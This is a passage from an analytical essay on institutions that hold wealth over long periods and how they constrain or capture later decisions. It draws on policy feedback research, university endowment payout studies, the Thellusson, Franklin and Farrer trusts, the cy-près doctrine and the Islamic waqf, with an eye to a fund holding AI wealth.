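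Gradual change can be either constraint or capture, depending on which rule it alters. Gradual shrinking of the budget for deliberation is a constraint that any future board would inherit, though a willing board could easily reverse it. The reserve and the reinterpreted waiting clause are capture, because in each case the board made a decision that belonged to the citizens.

### Policies that create their own supporters

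Landowners existed before the political reforms they resisted, but some groups exist only because a policy created them. In *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993), Paul Pierson argued that political scientists who explained policies by the politics behind them should also study how policies affect politics, an approach now called policy feedback. Policies give people resources they can use in politics, such as income and free time. They also affect how people understand their situation, including whether they see themselves as a group with a shared claim.

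Andrea Campbell's *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) traces this process through the history of US Social Security. Older Americans were once among the country's poorest and least politically active adults, but they became its most active age group as the pension programme grew. Pensions gave them money and allowed them to retire, which gave candidates and membership organisations a reason to recruit them. Richer people usually take more part in politics, but Campbell found that poorer pensioners, who depended more on Social Security, were more likely than richer ones to write to officials about it. Education and general interest in politics are hard to credit for this pattern, because both would make richer pensioners more likely to write.

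A lottery in Oregon tested more cleanly whether benefits themselves make people more politically active. In 2008 more people wanted Medicaid, which provides health insurance to people on low incomes, than the state had places for, so it drew names to decide who could apply. Katherine Baicker and Amy Finkelstein (2019) matched the names to voting records and found that gaining Medicaid raised turnout in that November's presidential election by about 7 per cent, but found no increase in later elections up to 2010. Receiving a benefit can evidently draw people into politics, but this one did not keep them active over two years, whereas Social Security had decades and the help of large organisations.

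Some benefit programmes discourage their recipients from making demands on government. Joe Soss (1999) interviewed recipients of two American benefits and found that people on means-tested family welfare, whose caseworkers had great power over them, often concluded that speaking up was pointless. People on disability insurance, which had clearer rules, were more confident that government would respond. Whether a fund creates a constituency will therefore depend on its design. A payment that nearly everyone can claim under clear rules, like the dividend from Alaska's oil fund, is close to ideal for this purpose.

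A constituency of recipients at first only constrains whoever is in charge, by making it politically harder to end the payments. The constraint becomes capture when recipients use their votes or money to choose who makes the decisions. The two are hard to distinguish when the payment is universal. Citizens drawn by lot could replace a captured board, but if every household receives the payment, each of those citizens would have a personal reason to keep it. They might reject a better use of the principal even if nobody had lobbied them.

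### Institutions that change what people want

The economist Samuel Bowles argued in *Endogenous Preferences* (1998) that preferences are endogenous, meaning that they depend partly on the institutions people live under. He argued that markets and other economic institutions affect how people interpret a situation, which traits are rewarded, and what parents and schools teach children. This calls into question the assumption, made so far in this section, that people know what they want and the holding body gets in their way. An economist who judges an institution by how well it satisfies preferences may be using a standard that the institution helped to set.

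In an often-cited experiment by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000), six of ten Israeli day-care centres introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Late collections roughly doubled, and they stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. One reading is that the fine turned an obligation to the teachers into a service with a price, and that removing the price did not restore the obligation. But parents may instead have learned that the centres would impose no harsher penalty, which would change their beliefs rather than their values. The researchers also followed the centres for only four weeks after the fine ended.

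Germany's division offers evidence over a longer period. Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) found that after reunification, East Germans were more likely than West Germans to want the state to provide for people, even after accounting for income and other economic interests. The gap was larger among older people, who had spent more of their lives under communism, and it was closing at a rate that would eliminate it in one to two generations. Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann (2020) later showed that the two regions already differed before 1945, for example in the size of the working class and in church attendance, and that many people had moved from East to West before the Berlin Wall went up. Communism therefore probably explains less of the gap than the simple comparison suggests. The larger gap among older people is still consistent with the idea that living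 under an institution changes preferences, though people also differ by age for other reasons.

A thirty-year waiting period lasts about one generation. Voters who are 40 when a fund's assembly first meets will have grown up with its payments, and perhaps attended schools it paid for. If they vote to keep the fund as it is, they may have thought carefully about it, or it may seem normal to them because they have known no other arrangement.

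A fund may shape the opinions of people who grow up under it, even if every option is still affordable and nobody has taken over the decision. Neither constraint nor capture describes this influence very well. Choosing new decision-makers by lot wouldn't remove it, because they would have grown up under the same fund. It becomes capture if the holder shapes opinion on purpose, for instance by paying for schools and newspapers that praise it.

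Collective reflection is meant to allow for the possibility that people may change their minds, so a change in preferences is not bad in itself. It matters whether the change came from arguments or from habit and dependence. One way to find out would be to set up several funds with different payout rules and give their citizens the same information and time for debate. If citizens in each place concluded that their own fund had the best rules, the funds probably influenced them more than the arguments did.

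### When accumulation becomes the goal

Managers' preferences can also change. People who manage money for a purpose may come to treat the size of the fund as an achievement in itself. American universities are a useful place to check for this because their endowments are supposed to support teaching and research, and most universities publish or report a rule for how much of the endowment they will spend.

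A common rule for university endowments is to pay out 5 per cent of the endowment's average value over the past three years. If those values were $70 million, $80 million and $90 million, the university receives $4 million. Losses during the current year count only in later years' payouts, so they should not affect this year's. If anything, a university that treated its endowment as insurance would pay out more in a bad year.

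Brown, Dimmock and colleagues (2014) found in *How University Endowments Respond to Financial Market Shocks* that universities paid out less than their own rules implied after investment losses, but did not pay out more than the rules implied after gains. Their detailed estimates, given in a 2012 draft, use data on payouts from 1993 to 2009 at about 200 American universities that award doctorates. They mainly compared universities of the same type, public or private, in the same state and year, and allowed for lasting differences between individual universities. A 10 per cent investment loss was associated with payouts 8 to 11 per cent lower in the same year, and a 10 per cent gain with payouts at most 3 per cent higher.

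A loss equal to a tenth of a university's annual spending lowered the payout rate, normally around 5 per cent of the endowment, by 0.17 to 0.19 percentage points. For the 69 endowments with enough detail to calculate what the stated rule required, the same loss left the payout rate 0.47 to 0.57 points below that level. A loss of that size was also associated with 2.9 per cent fewer tenured and tenure-track academics in the same year and a further 6.1 per cent fewer in the next, relative to similar universities. The number of secretarial and maintenance staff fell too, but the number of administrators did not.

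The most suggestive result concerns university presidents, who usually have a good deal of influence over payouts. Brown and colleagues compared each endowment with its value when the current president took office. When the two values were within 10 per cent of each other, a loss worth a tenth of the university's budget cut the payout rate by about 0.46 percentage points. When the gap was larger, they found no significant effect. Prudence alone would not explain why the starting value mattered, so some presidents seem to have been reluctant to leave behind a smaller endowment than they had inherited.

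More innocent explanations are possible. For most of the period, state laws stopped universities from spending out of a donated fund once it was worth less than the original gift. Anderson (2019) notes in *What Constitutes Prudent Spending from Private College Endowments* that the 2008 crisis left many gift funds in this position. But Brown and colleagues estimated what each university could legally have spent, and the pattern remained. Managers might also have become more pessimistic about future returns or government grants. The comparisons within states and years remove any change in outlook that similar universities shared, but not extra pessimism among those that had lost most.

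Rosen and Sappington (2016), in *The Impact of Endowment Shocks on Payouts*, object to the earlier study's definition of a shock. Under that definition, an endowment with a guaranteed 3 per cent return would have a positive shock every year, even though the return was expected. About three quarters of the observations were positive, and the negative ones came mostly from two market crashes, so the study was mostly comparing crashes with a mixture of good and ordinary years. Rosen and Sappington instead predicted each endowment's value from its previous two years and defined the shock as the difference between the actual and predicted values. Across more than 700 institutions, an unexpected 10 per cent rise or fall changed the next year's payout by about 13 per cent in the same direction, with no significant effect in the current year. When they applied the original measure to their larger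 sample, they could not reject the hypothesis that universities respond equally to gains and losses.

Their criticism of the measure is fair, but their own estimates are too imprecise to settle the matter. Their 13 per cent figure has a margin of error of roughly 13 points either way, for both gains and losses, so they could have missed a substantial difference between the two. Their sample also includes many small colleges, whose presidents may behave differently, and they did not test the result about presidents' starting values. The evidence is weak that universities in general hoard. The narrower finding about presidents near their starting value is more interesting, and nobody in this exchange has refuted it, but it rests on about 12 per cent of the observations.

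More recent totals also do not settle whether institutions are hoarding their endowments. The AAU, an association of leading research universities, reports that institutions in a national survey spent $33.4 billion from their endowments in the 2025 financial year, 11 per cent more than the year before, at a difficult time for higher education. The increase is evidence against determined hoarding, but a payout rule based on past endowment values also raises spending after several good years in the market, without any decision to be generous.

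What universities spend extra money on may matter more than how quickly they spend it. Bulman (2025), in *The Effect of Endowments on Access to Selective Colleges and Universities*, studied 201 private American institutions from 2003 to 2023, comparing similarly ranked colleges with different investment returns. Colleges kept nearly all of their returns at first and spent more in later years. Doubling the endowment raised core spending by 23 per cent, or about $15,000 per student. Colleges did not use the money to admit more students. Financial aid became somewhat more generous, but higher list prices offset most of the increase. The colleges became more selective and rose in the rankings, and their share of Black, Hispanic and American Indian students was about 5 percentage points lower.

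According to Bulman, these institutions' mission statements consistently emphasise access and diversity. Their leaders could put money to other uses without hoarding it or breaking a rule, because "supporting the university" covers a better laboratory as easily as another hundred students. This is a quiet form of capture, in which the people in charge of the wealth decide what its stated purpose means. Where a law or a donor forbids the spending, the same low payout is a constraint that a new president would also face. A body that holds AI wealth until people agree on a final use would give its managers even more discretion, because they could present almost any spending, or none, as preparation for that decision.

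## English and American trusts told to accumulate for later generations

Trustees own a trust's property but may use it only as the founder directed. Some founders have told them to save for generations before spending. Peter Thellusson did this in 1797 for his descendants, and Gaspard Farrer did it in 1928 for the British nation. Benjamin Franklin's 1790 gifts to Boston and Philadelphia, also held in trust, were to grow through small loans. Thellusson and Farrer chose the final use themselves, but Franklin left much of that choice to people born long after his death. His gifts are therefore the closest of the three to an institution that holds AI wealth until people decide how to use it.

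### Thellusson's will

Thellusson, a London merchant, left land yielding about £5,000 a year and other property worth over £600,000. According to the encyclopedia article *Thellusson v Woodford*, his will required the trustees to save the income until every child, grandchild and great-grandchild living at his death had died. They would then divide the total among his surviving descendants. If the family died out, the money would go towards the national debt.

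The courts upheld the will. Topham, in *The Rule Against Accumulation*, explains that English law then had no separate limit on saving income. Founders only had to obey the rule against perpetuities, which in essence required that ownership of the property be settled no later than 21 years after the death of someone alive when the trust began. Thellusson's will met this rule because its waiting period ended with such a death.

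One estimate put the final value of Thellusson's estate at over £14 million, an enormous sum for a private family. If the land was worth £100,000, the estate began at about £700,000, and at 5 per cent a year it would have grown twentyfold in 61 years. Parliament responded with the Accumulations Act 1800, which came too late to affect Thellusson's will. The legal treatise chapter *Accumulations* says the Act let founders have income saved for only one of four periods: their own lifetime, the 21 years after their death, the childhood of anyone living when they died, or the childhood of people who would otherwise receive the income.

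The estate never grew into the fortune that the actuary William Morgan had projected, which was nearly £3.7 million by 1825, before expenses. In July 1833, Parliament debated a bill to take the estate out of the hands of the Court of Chancery, which had supervised it for decades. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, one member said that the estate produced about £25,000 a year. If the land yielded 3 to 3.5 per cent, the estate was worth roughly £700,000 to £850,000, so 36 years of saving had added little.

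Members of Parliament mostly blamed lawyers for the shortfall. A schedule to the bill put legal and management costs since Thellusson's death at £178,827, or nearly £5,000 a year. But if the trustees had invested that money at 5 per cent, it would have grown to only about £480,000 by 1833, roughly a sixth of the gap between Morgan's projection and the estate's apparent value. Poor investment returns probably mattered more, since Thellusson had told the trustees to buy land, which usually returned less than 5 per cent. The figures are rough, and members disagreed about whether the lawyers were taking £9,000 a year or £3,000.

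William Tooke, a member of Parliament who had doubts about the bill, added that the family had directed all the proceedings and that the trustees had bought estates for its convenience. If so, the relatives whom Thellusson had tried to exclude gained influence over the fund while they waited. Several supporters insisted that the bill would not alter the will but only carry it out more fully. Sir Robert Peel called the will almost insane and backed the bill as an exception to his usual respect for the courts.

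The waiting period ended in 1856, when the last of the people whose lives set its length died. The heirs then went to court over who should inherit, and the House of Lords decided the case in June 1859. By most accounts, the winners received little more than Thellusson had bequeathed.

### Franklin's gifts to Boston and Philadelphia

Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia in a 1789 codicil to his will, the year before he died. The cities were to lend the money to married craftsmen under 25 who had completed an apprenticeship. Each could borrow between £15 and £60 if two respectable citizens guaranteed the loan, and would repay a tenth of the principal each year with 5 per cent interest. Similar loans had helped Franklin start out as a printer.

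Under the codicil's timetable, Franklin expected each fund to hold £131,000 after 100 years. The managers would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the remaining £31,000 for another century. He suggested projects such as bridges, aqueducts and baths for Boston, and piped water for Philadelphia. After 200 years he expected each city's fund to hold £4,061,000, with £1,061,000 going to the city's inhabitants and £3 million to the state government. He did not specify a purpose for these last sums, "not presuming to carry my views farther."

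Franklin's sums follow from compound interest at 5 per cent, which multiplies money by about 131.5 in a century. He rounded this down to 131, and 31,000 × 131 = 4,061,000. But his sums assume that managers keep every pound lent out, that every borrower repays and that nobody charges for running the fund.

Franklin's loans were for young craftsmen who had served apprenticeships, but fewer men did so as factories replaced workshops, and those who did often could not find the two guarantors they needed. Boston's managers put much of the money into a life insurance and investment company, and by 1891 the fund held about $391,000. Franklin had projected £131,000, or about $580,000 at the exchange rate of his day. The fund fell a third short because it grew by an average of about 4.6 per cent a year instead of 5. Philadelphia's managers kept closer to Franklin's plan and went on lending to craftsmen,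 many of whom did not repay, and their fund grew far less than Boston's.

In the 1890s, Bostonians had to work out who was entitled to choose the public works. Franklin had named the town's selectmen and the ministers of its oldest Episcopalian, Congregational and Presbyterian churches as managers, but Boston had become a city in 1822 and no longer had selectmen. The state's highest court eventually settled who should replace them. The managers chose a technical school, and the industrialist Andrew Carnegie gave a matching sum. The school opened in 1908 as the Franklin Union. In Philadelphia, some of Franklin's descendants sued for the money and lost. The city's trustees gave the first payout to the Franklin Institute, a scientific society, which later put it towards its museum.

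Boston's school then sought the rest of the money. Around 1960, the city and state were willing to give up their shares, and the school's supporters tried to obtain the second fund early, but the state's highest court ruled that they had to follow Franklin's timetable. When the 200 years ended in the early 1990s, Boston's fund held nearly $5 million and Philadelphia's a little over $2 million. Franklin had projected about $18 million for each. After further argument, the school received Boston's money. Philadelphia used the city's share for scholarships for young people learning trades, and Pennsylvania's legislature decided how to use the larger share.

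Franklin had not restricted how the second payout could be used, but the first created a school with a building, staff and students, which then had good reason to want the second. The same feedback appeared in the hypothetical fund whose early grants made later grants in the same field more attractive. Bostonians might have chosen the school anyway, since training young tradesmen was close to what Franklin cared about. But anyone proposing another use had to compete with a school that had been preparing its claim for decades.

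### A fund to pay off the national debt

Farrer, a retired partner in the bank Barings, wanted to free Britain from a national debt that the First World War had raised from £0.6 billion to over £7 billion. He gave about £500,000 anonymously. The High Court judge Zacaroli (2020) recounts in *Attorney General v Zedra Fiduciary Services (UK) Ltd & Ors* that Farrer could have paid off a little debt at once, but he thought that seeing a fund grow would persuade other rich people to contribute. The largest later gift, from Lord Dalziel, was worth over £400,000, and nobody has given anything since the 1980s.

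The plan was unlawful under the existing rules on saving income, so Parliament passed an exception in 1927 for funds meant to reduce the national debt. The drafters considered limiting the saving to 100 years, but instead let the Treasury refuse such a gift within three months of learning that it had taken effect. Some people worried that private trustees managing so much money might distort financial markets.

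Under the deed of January 1928, Barings had to reinvest all income until the National Fund, alone or with other money, could pay off the entire debt. The trustees could release part of the fund earlier to reduce the debt if "national exigencies" required, but they had to keep a substantial part for paying it off in full. The deed would have bound any other trustees in the same way, even citizens drawn by lot.

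The fund grew from £536,384 in 1928, about 0.007 per cent of the debt, to £512.2 million in July 2020, about 0.026 per cent. Including later gifts, it grew by an average of roughly 7.7 per cent a year. If the debt had stayed at its 1928 level of £7.6 billion and the fund had kept growing at that rate, it could have paid off the debt around 2057. But the debt grew by about 6.2 per cent a year, to £2,004 billion. If both had continued growing at these rates, the fund would have needed roughly another 600 years to match the debt.

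Farrer's mistake was reasonable at the time. In the 1920s the government was paying into its own fund to retire the debt, and few economists thought that repayment should wait. Martin Ellison, an economist who gave evidence for the trustee, ran 10,000 projections using returns that people in 1928 might have expected and assuming that the debt stayed constant. In all the reasonable cases the fund eventually paid it off. In *The Curious Case of the National Fund* (2024), Ellison attributes the plan's failure to changing attitudes to government debt. A founder who protects a fund against its own trustees still cannot protect it against a later public that no longer shares the goal.

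The Attorney General, who represents the public interest in charities, asked the High Court to release the money in 2018. Relatives of Farrer and Dalziel claimed it for themselves, arguing that the charitable gift would begin only when the fund was large enough, or that its purpose had been impossible from the start. Zacaroli rejected both arguments in November 2020. He found that words in the deed such as "until" and "then" delayed the spending but did not make the gift conditional. He also found that in 1928 the purpose had a realistic chance of eventually being achieved, although it had since become practically impossible.

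The manager had changed too. Farrer had chosen Barings for its long experience in finance. After Barings collapsed, Barclays took over and later sold its trust business to Zedra, according to a note on the case by the barristers' chambers Serle Court. Since 1986 the trustee's fee has been a percentage of the fund's value, which gives a manager a reason to keep the fund large. Nothing in the judgments suggests that Zedra acted for this reason, and one option put forward for its scheme was to give all the money away immediately.

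### How a court chooses a new purpose

Cy-près, from the Norman French for "as near as possible", is the doctrine by which a court redirects a charitable gift to a purpose close to the original when the original can no longer sensibly be carried out. Judges once applied it strictly. In 1873, for example, a court refused to let money from old charities for freeing imprisoned debtors pay for a school for convicts' children, because the donors had shown no interest in education.

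Eight years later the Court of Appeal took a more generous view of a 1643 gift, which had paid for land worth £10 a year. Half the income was for the poor of Kensington and half was for apprenticing poor boys. Kensington had since grown from a village into a wealthy suburb, and the income had risen to more than £2,000 a year. The court allowed a scheme that also paid for hospitals, schooling and evening classes. Lord Justice James reasoned that following the gift's exact terms would defeat its spirit, because most poor families no longer wanted apprenticeships.

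The Charities Act 2011 now lets a court change a gift's purpose only in certain circumstances, for example when nobody can carry out the original purpose or when it is no longer a suitable and effective use of the money. In choosing a new purpose, the court must consider the spirit of the gift, the desirability of staying close to the original purpose, and the need for a purpose that is suitable and effective today.

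Zacaroli (2022), in *HM Attorney General v Zedra Fiduciary Services (UK) Ltd*, had to choose between two schemes for a fund by then worth about £600 million. The Attorney General proposed replacing the clause about waiting with a date, so the money would reduce the national debt at once. Zedra proposed a new trust for general charitable purposes in the United Kingdom, with an advisory board. Its trustee could give the money away immediately, make grants over time, or pass grants and loans through existing charities. Zedra preferred the last option.

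Paying down debt would have almost no noticeable effect, and Zedra's lawyer called the idea "a futile, symbolic gesture". Ellison calculated that the payment would save £5.6 million a year in interest, enough to raise spending by £1.19 per primary school pupil. The government expected the debt to rise by about £183 billion that year, so £600 million would cover around 29 hours of the increase.

Zacaroli agreed that other charities could do a great deal of good with the money, but chose debt reduction. Farrer had wanted to help the nation by freeing it from debt, and reducing the debt was close to paying it off. The need for an effective purpose favoured Zedra, but not enough to outweigh that similarity. He stressed that he was not deciding on the best use of £600 million.

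The Court of Appeal upheld the decision, but Lewison (2023), who gave the leading judgment in *Zedra Fiduciary Services (UK) Ltd v Attorney General*, disagreed with parts of Zacaroli's reasoning. Zacaroli had thought that a gift to the nation was charitable only if it went towards the national debt. Lewison pointed to an earlier case in which a court accepted as charitable a man's gift of his estate to "my country England". The judges also heard that officials in practice use gifts with no stated purpose to reduce the debt, though nobody could say clearly what authority they had to do so. If a founder leaves the final use open, officials may therefore decide it by following their usual practice.

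The cy-près doctrine let people escape a rule that could never have worked, but gave them little choice about what replaced it. Sanderson and colleagues defend the ruling but argue that it exposes flaws in reforms meant to make the doctrine more flexible. Lewison noted that courts may depart from the spirit of a gift, particularly if the original purpose has become useless or harmful. But Farrer's secondary purpose, reducing the debt in an emergency, was still achievable, so Lewison saw no reason to look for another.

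The money finally reached the government in the financial year 2024–25. The Commissioners for the Reduction of the National Debt's *CRND receipts and payments accounts* (2026) show £585.1 million of donations and bequests for that year. In January 2026 the UK Debt Management Office's *Cancellation of gilt held in the Donations and Bequests Account* (2026) announced that a government bond with a face value of £607.4 million would be cancelled as a result of a donation. GB News' *UK turns to 100-year-old fund to pay off £607million of national debt* identified the donor as the National Fund. Total government debt was then over £2.8 trillion.

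### Objections to binding later generations

Anne-Robert-Jacques Turgot, later France's finance minister, attacked permanent endowments in "Fondation", a 1757 article for the *Encyclopédie*. He argued that founders often misjudge what society needs, and that needs change even when founders judge them correctly. Founders also cannot pass on their enthusiasm, so administrators come to treat the work as routine. If every person who had ever lived had kept a tomb, Turgot wrote, the living would eventually have to plough up the graves to grow food. He concluded that governments may redirect old endowments, and he preferred associations funded by regular subscriptions, because members can stop paying when the work is no longer useful.

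John Stuart Mill argued in an 1833 essay on church and corporation property that a founder's wishes reflect what one person thought at one moment and might have rejected the next day. He would have respected a founder's instructions for about as long as people can reasonably foresee, then let the state revise them. (Thomas Jefferson had applied a similar principle to legislation, proposing that laws expire after about nineteen years.) Mill still valued endowments, and in an 1869 essay he defended them as a way to support unpopular ideas and experiments in education that neither the market nor the government would fund.

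A trust that leaves its final use open avoids part of this criticism, because its founder does not claim to know what people will need. Franklin's second payout was open in this way, unlike Farrer's fund. But an open purpose does not stop administrators from losing interest or help people who need the money while the trust is saving it. Turgot's subscriptions would solve both problems, but they would give up the large reserve that makes a later choice valuable. Endowments under Islamic law, which are usually meant to last forever, face many of the same difficulties.

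The usual reply is that people will give less if they expect later generations to ignore their terms. The National's *Judge resolves dispute over former banker's efforts to pay UK national debt* (2022) reported that, after the 2022 ruling, the Attorney General called respect for a donor's wishes a fundamental principle of charity law. The law firm Mills & Reeve suggested that protecting donors' trust might be worth more in the long run than a better use of this fund. Farrer's conduct supports the point, since he had arranged to take his money back if Parliament did not pass the law he wanted.

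An earlier judge, whom Lewison quotes, also warned that if circumstances change and courts do nothing, a gift may achieve much less than its donor hoped. How donors would respond if courts did step in is an empirical question, but the judges treat it as common sense. A rule that allowed changes only after fifty years, for example, might deter few people, because most donors care most about the near future. The worry about deterring donors also matters less when the wealth comes from a tax or a legal settlement, since nobody has to be persuaded to give it.

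### Limits on saving today

English law has since reversed its position on Thellusson. For new trusts that took effect from 6 April 2010, the Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009 abolished the limits on saving income in private trusts, which can generally last 125 years, but kept a limit for charitable trusts. Charity trustees may add income to the principal for 21 years, or for the founder's lifetime if the deed says so, unless a court or the Charity Commission provides otherwise. After that they must spend the income on the charity's purposes, although they may be able to keep the principal. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, had argued for keeping this limit because the public has an interest in charities spending their income.

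In *The Lurking Rule Against Accumulations of Income*, the legal scholar Sitkoff counted twenty US states that had abolished the rule against perpetuities for trusts in order to attract trust business and its fees. Sitkoff warned that the less familiar rule against accumulations might still limit how long such trusts can save.

The English limit would affect a charitable trust set up to hold AI wealth during thirty years of reflection. If the trust began with 100 units, earned 4 per cent a year and saved all its income, it would have about 228 units after 21 years and, if there were no limit, 324 by year 30. The limit would require its trustees to start spending about 9 units a year in year 22, before anyone had decided what the wealth was for. The recipients would then have nine years to become used to the money before the period of reflection ended.

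## The Islamic waqf

A waqf is an endowment under Islamic law whose income pays for a stated service. The founder permanently gave up land or buildings and set out in a deed what the income was for. A caretaker managed the property and ran the service, and a local judge enforced the deed. Islamic law let founders control property this way forever, whereas English judges and Parliament gradually limited how long the founder of a private trust could control it.

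From about the eighth century to the nineteenth, people in the Middle East relied on waqfs for many services that governments now provide. In *The Provision of Public Goods under Islamic Law* (2001), the economist Timur Kuran lists waqfs that funded mosques, hospitals, fountains, a lighthouse, picnics for a guild, and care for storks. In the late eighteenth century, charitable complexes in Istanbul fed up to 30,000 people a day in a city of about 700,000.

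The founder of a waqf chose its final use at the start, so waqfs were not a way to postpone that decision. But they held so much wealth for so long that historians can study how they affected the societies around them, which is harder to do with a single trust like Franklin's or Farrer's.

### Why owners gave up their property

Rulers in the region often seized private wealth, especially from officials who fell out of favour. Waqf property was safer because people regarded it as sacred, so a ruler who took it looked impious. In the 1470s the Ottoman sultan Mehmed II turned hundreds of villages owned by waqfs into state property, but the reaction was so strong that his son gave them back.

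Founders could also keep much of the benefit. Many appointed themselves the first caretaker, typically paid 10 to 15 per cent of the waqf's income, hired their relatives and chose their successors. The Quran reserves two thirds of an estate for particular relatives, but a waqf let the founder favour some of them over others. Islamic Law Blog's *Review :: Powers on the Role of Endowments, waqf, in Inheritance* (2017) notes that family endowments were very popular but caused much litigation, partly because they could last forever.

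In return for this protection, society expected founders to provide a public service. Kuran cites a study of eighteenth-century Ottoman waqfs in which 7 per cent served only the founder's family, 18 per cent were strictly charitable, and 75 per cent did some of both.

*Institutional Roots of Authoritarian Rule in the Middle East* (Kuran 2013), a working paper that became a 2016 article, collects estimates of how much waqfs held.

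| Place and date | Estimated waqf share | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt, 1517 | Half of land | Ottoman land survey |
| Anatolia, 1530 | 27% of tax revenue | Statistical sampling |
| Anatolia, 1601–1700 | 26.8% of tax revenue | Statistical sampling |
| Turkey, 1800 | Three quarters of landed property | Officials' opinions and reports |
| Algiers, 1830 | Half of the city's buildings | French land survey |
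| Anatolia, 1801–1900 | 15.8% of tax revenue | Statistical sampling |
| Damascus area, 1922 | More than half of real estate | Historians' impressions |

The three-quarters figure is the most striking but also one of the least reliable. Kuran's 2001 article gives the same share for Turkey's arable land in 1923, more than a century later. The sampled figures are better, but they measure tax revenue rather than land. To estimate the waqfs' share of revenue from real estate, Kuran notes that real estate produced about half of Ottoman tax revenue. If all the waqfs' 27 per cent came from that half, they received 27/50, or 54 per cent, of the revenue from land and buildings. Holdings also varied by place and period. Around 1923, waqfs had only about an eighth of Egypt's cultivated land. Waqfs clearly controlled a large part of the region's property, but any single percentage is very uncertain.

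### How fixed deeds locked up wealth

Kuran argues that waqfs suited a slowly changing medieval economy but later held the Middle East back. Caretakers were bound by the founder's deed. Suppose a founder endowed an inn for travelling merchants, and two centuries later the trade route moved. Unless the deed allowed it, the caretaker could not spend the income on a port, or even on another inn. If the original service became impossible, the income went to the poor, whereas under cy-près it would go to a purpose close to the founder's.

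Deeds could also fix how a caretaker managed the property. If a founder wrote that a farm should grow cabbages, the caretaker could not plant apple trees. In 1789 the caretaker of a large soup kitchen in Jerusalem refused to hire a money changer whom some of the staff wanted, because its 1552 deed did not provide for one. Founders could authorise changes in advance, and Ottoman deeds usually included a standard list of them. But unless the deed provided otherwise, the caretaker could make only one set of changes, after which the rules could not be changed again.

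A waqf could not rewrite its own rules because it had no legal personality, meaning that it could not act in its own name under the law. Its caretaker went to court as an individual. European cities and universities, by contrast, were often corporations, which could sue, make contracts and amend their own procedures. Europe also had rigid trusts, but Kuran thinks they were easier to alter than waqfs.

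Waqfs could not usually pool their resources either. Ten waqfs that each maintained a fountain could not merge to build one network of pipes, even if that would have been much cheaper, unless their founders had foreseen it. This mattered more in the nineteenth century, when residents began to want water delivered to their homes. Istanbul set up a modern municipality on European models in 1856, and Tunis did the same in 1858. Meanwhile, governments took over waqf property on a large scale. The Turkish nationalist Ziya Gökalp wrote a poem asking why the dead "control the reins of the living".

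Kuran draws on North's work and shares his view that a successful commitment tends to become entrenched. The belief that waqfs were sacred protected their property from rulers, but it also made their rules very hard for later generations to change, because reformers risked seeming to attack Islam.

### Services without a say

Kuran's later argument is about politics. People could use waqf fountains, schools and hospitals all their lives without helping to run one. A waqf's beneficiaries did not choose the caretaker, see the accounts or decide what the waqf provided. The caretaker was bound by the founder's deed and answered to the judge, and did not have to show that a school taught well or that its pupils' parents were satisfied.

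Waqfs also gave people little reason to organise across neighbourhoods. If thieves were stealing supplies from several schools, each caretaker could ask the state for help, but waqf rules did not let them form an association of schools. The pupils' parents could legally have acted together, but they had no existing organisation or leader. In Europe, cities, guilds and universities formed alliances that limited what kings could do. Kuran concludes that waqfs, despite their wealth, helped keep rulers unchecked and left people without the skills self-government requires.

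Court records from seventeenth-century Istanbul give some support. Of 1,544 cases involving waqfs, Kuran counts only six that accused a caretaker of mismanagement or fraud, none of them brought by a beneficiary. A footnote in the same paper gives a different count of 26 mismanagement cases, some brought by beneficiaries named in the deed and one by a group of beneficiaries. Even 26 is under 2 per cent of the total. Kuran attributes the low number to court fees, fear of retaliation and lack of information. It could also mean that most caretakers did their jobs adequately, or that people settled complaints informally.

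In the Anatolian town of Sivas, 1,902 caretakers were replaced between 1700 and 1850, 74 per cent of them because they had died in office. In most of the other cases, a caretaker retired and a son took over. Caretakers were rarely removed for poor financial management. These figures show how secure caretakers were in their positions, but they don't measure what the townspeople thought of them.

If Kuran is right, a holding body can damage a later decision without spending the money or taking over the vote. A fund might pay for schools and clinics for thirty years, tell the public nothing about its finances, and then ask citizens to choose its final use. Those citizens would have all the money and full legal authority, but few would know how to compare the fund's budgets or build a coalition behind a proposal, so they would depend on its staff to tell them what was possible. Citizens chosen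 by lot would have had no practice either.

The hardest part of the argument to establish is that these habits outlived the waqfs. Modern waqfs are very different. In Turkey they have boards, publish accounts and can change their aims. Kuran argues that the old habits survived because the state agencies that replaced the waqfs hired many of the same caretakers and judges, and because the public still expected to receive services passively. Kuran (2023) adds in *The Islamic Waqf’s Long Civic Shadow* that a century is a short time to develop civic skills. He also cites laboratory experiments in which people carried their behaviour over from one game to another, but these are weak evidence about habits that families pass down for generations.

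Surveys find less trust in strangers in the Middle East than in rich democracies. In 2005, Turkey had 94 active associations per 100,000 people, and Egypt had 36. Kuran's theory could explain why civic life is weak in both countries, but so could the restrictive laws and police surveillance he also describes.

### How rigid were waqfs in practice?

Many historians think waqfs were more adaptable than their rules suggest. Some founders let caretakers sell or exchange property, and judges could approve exchanges even when the deed did not mention them. Kuran reports Miriam Hoexter's finding that an Algiers waqf benefiting Mecca and Medina enlarged its endowment between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries by trading assets shrewdly. He also describes Haim Gerber's example of a rich mosque whose congregation had moved away. A Palestinian jurist, asked whether another mosque could have the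 endowment, replied that the law left room for individual interpretation.

The cash waqf was a larger departure because its endowment was money. The caretaker lent the money out and used the return to pay for the service. He could move money from one trade to another by lending to different people. Critics objected that money might not last and that lending at interest was sinful, but by the sixteenth century cash waqfs made up more than half of new Ottoman waqfs.

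In *Ottoman Cash Waqfs Revisited* (2010), Murat Cizakca used registers from the city of Bursa to see how long cash waqfs lasted. He traced 761 of them between 1555 and 1823, and 148 (19 per cent) survived for more than a century. He considers this a minimum, because clerks often left out the neighbourhood, which he needed to identify a waqf. Waqfs founded after 1723 also could not reach a hundred years before the registers ended. But he describes the 761 as waqfs that appear in several years' registers, so ones that failed quickly may be missing.

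Kuran cites the same survival rate as evidence that waqfs were rigid, because their deeds often fixed the interest rate. If a waqf had to lend at 10 per cent while moneylenders elsewhere paid 15, its caretaker could borrow 1,000 coins from it, lend them on and keep 50 a year. Some caretakers in Bursa borrowed from their own waqfs to lend at higher rates in Ankara and Istanbul. But nobody has worked out a survival rate for waqfs that owned real estate, so we can't tell whether 19 per cent is good or bad.

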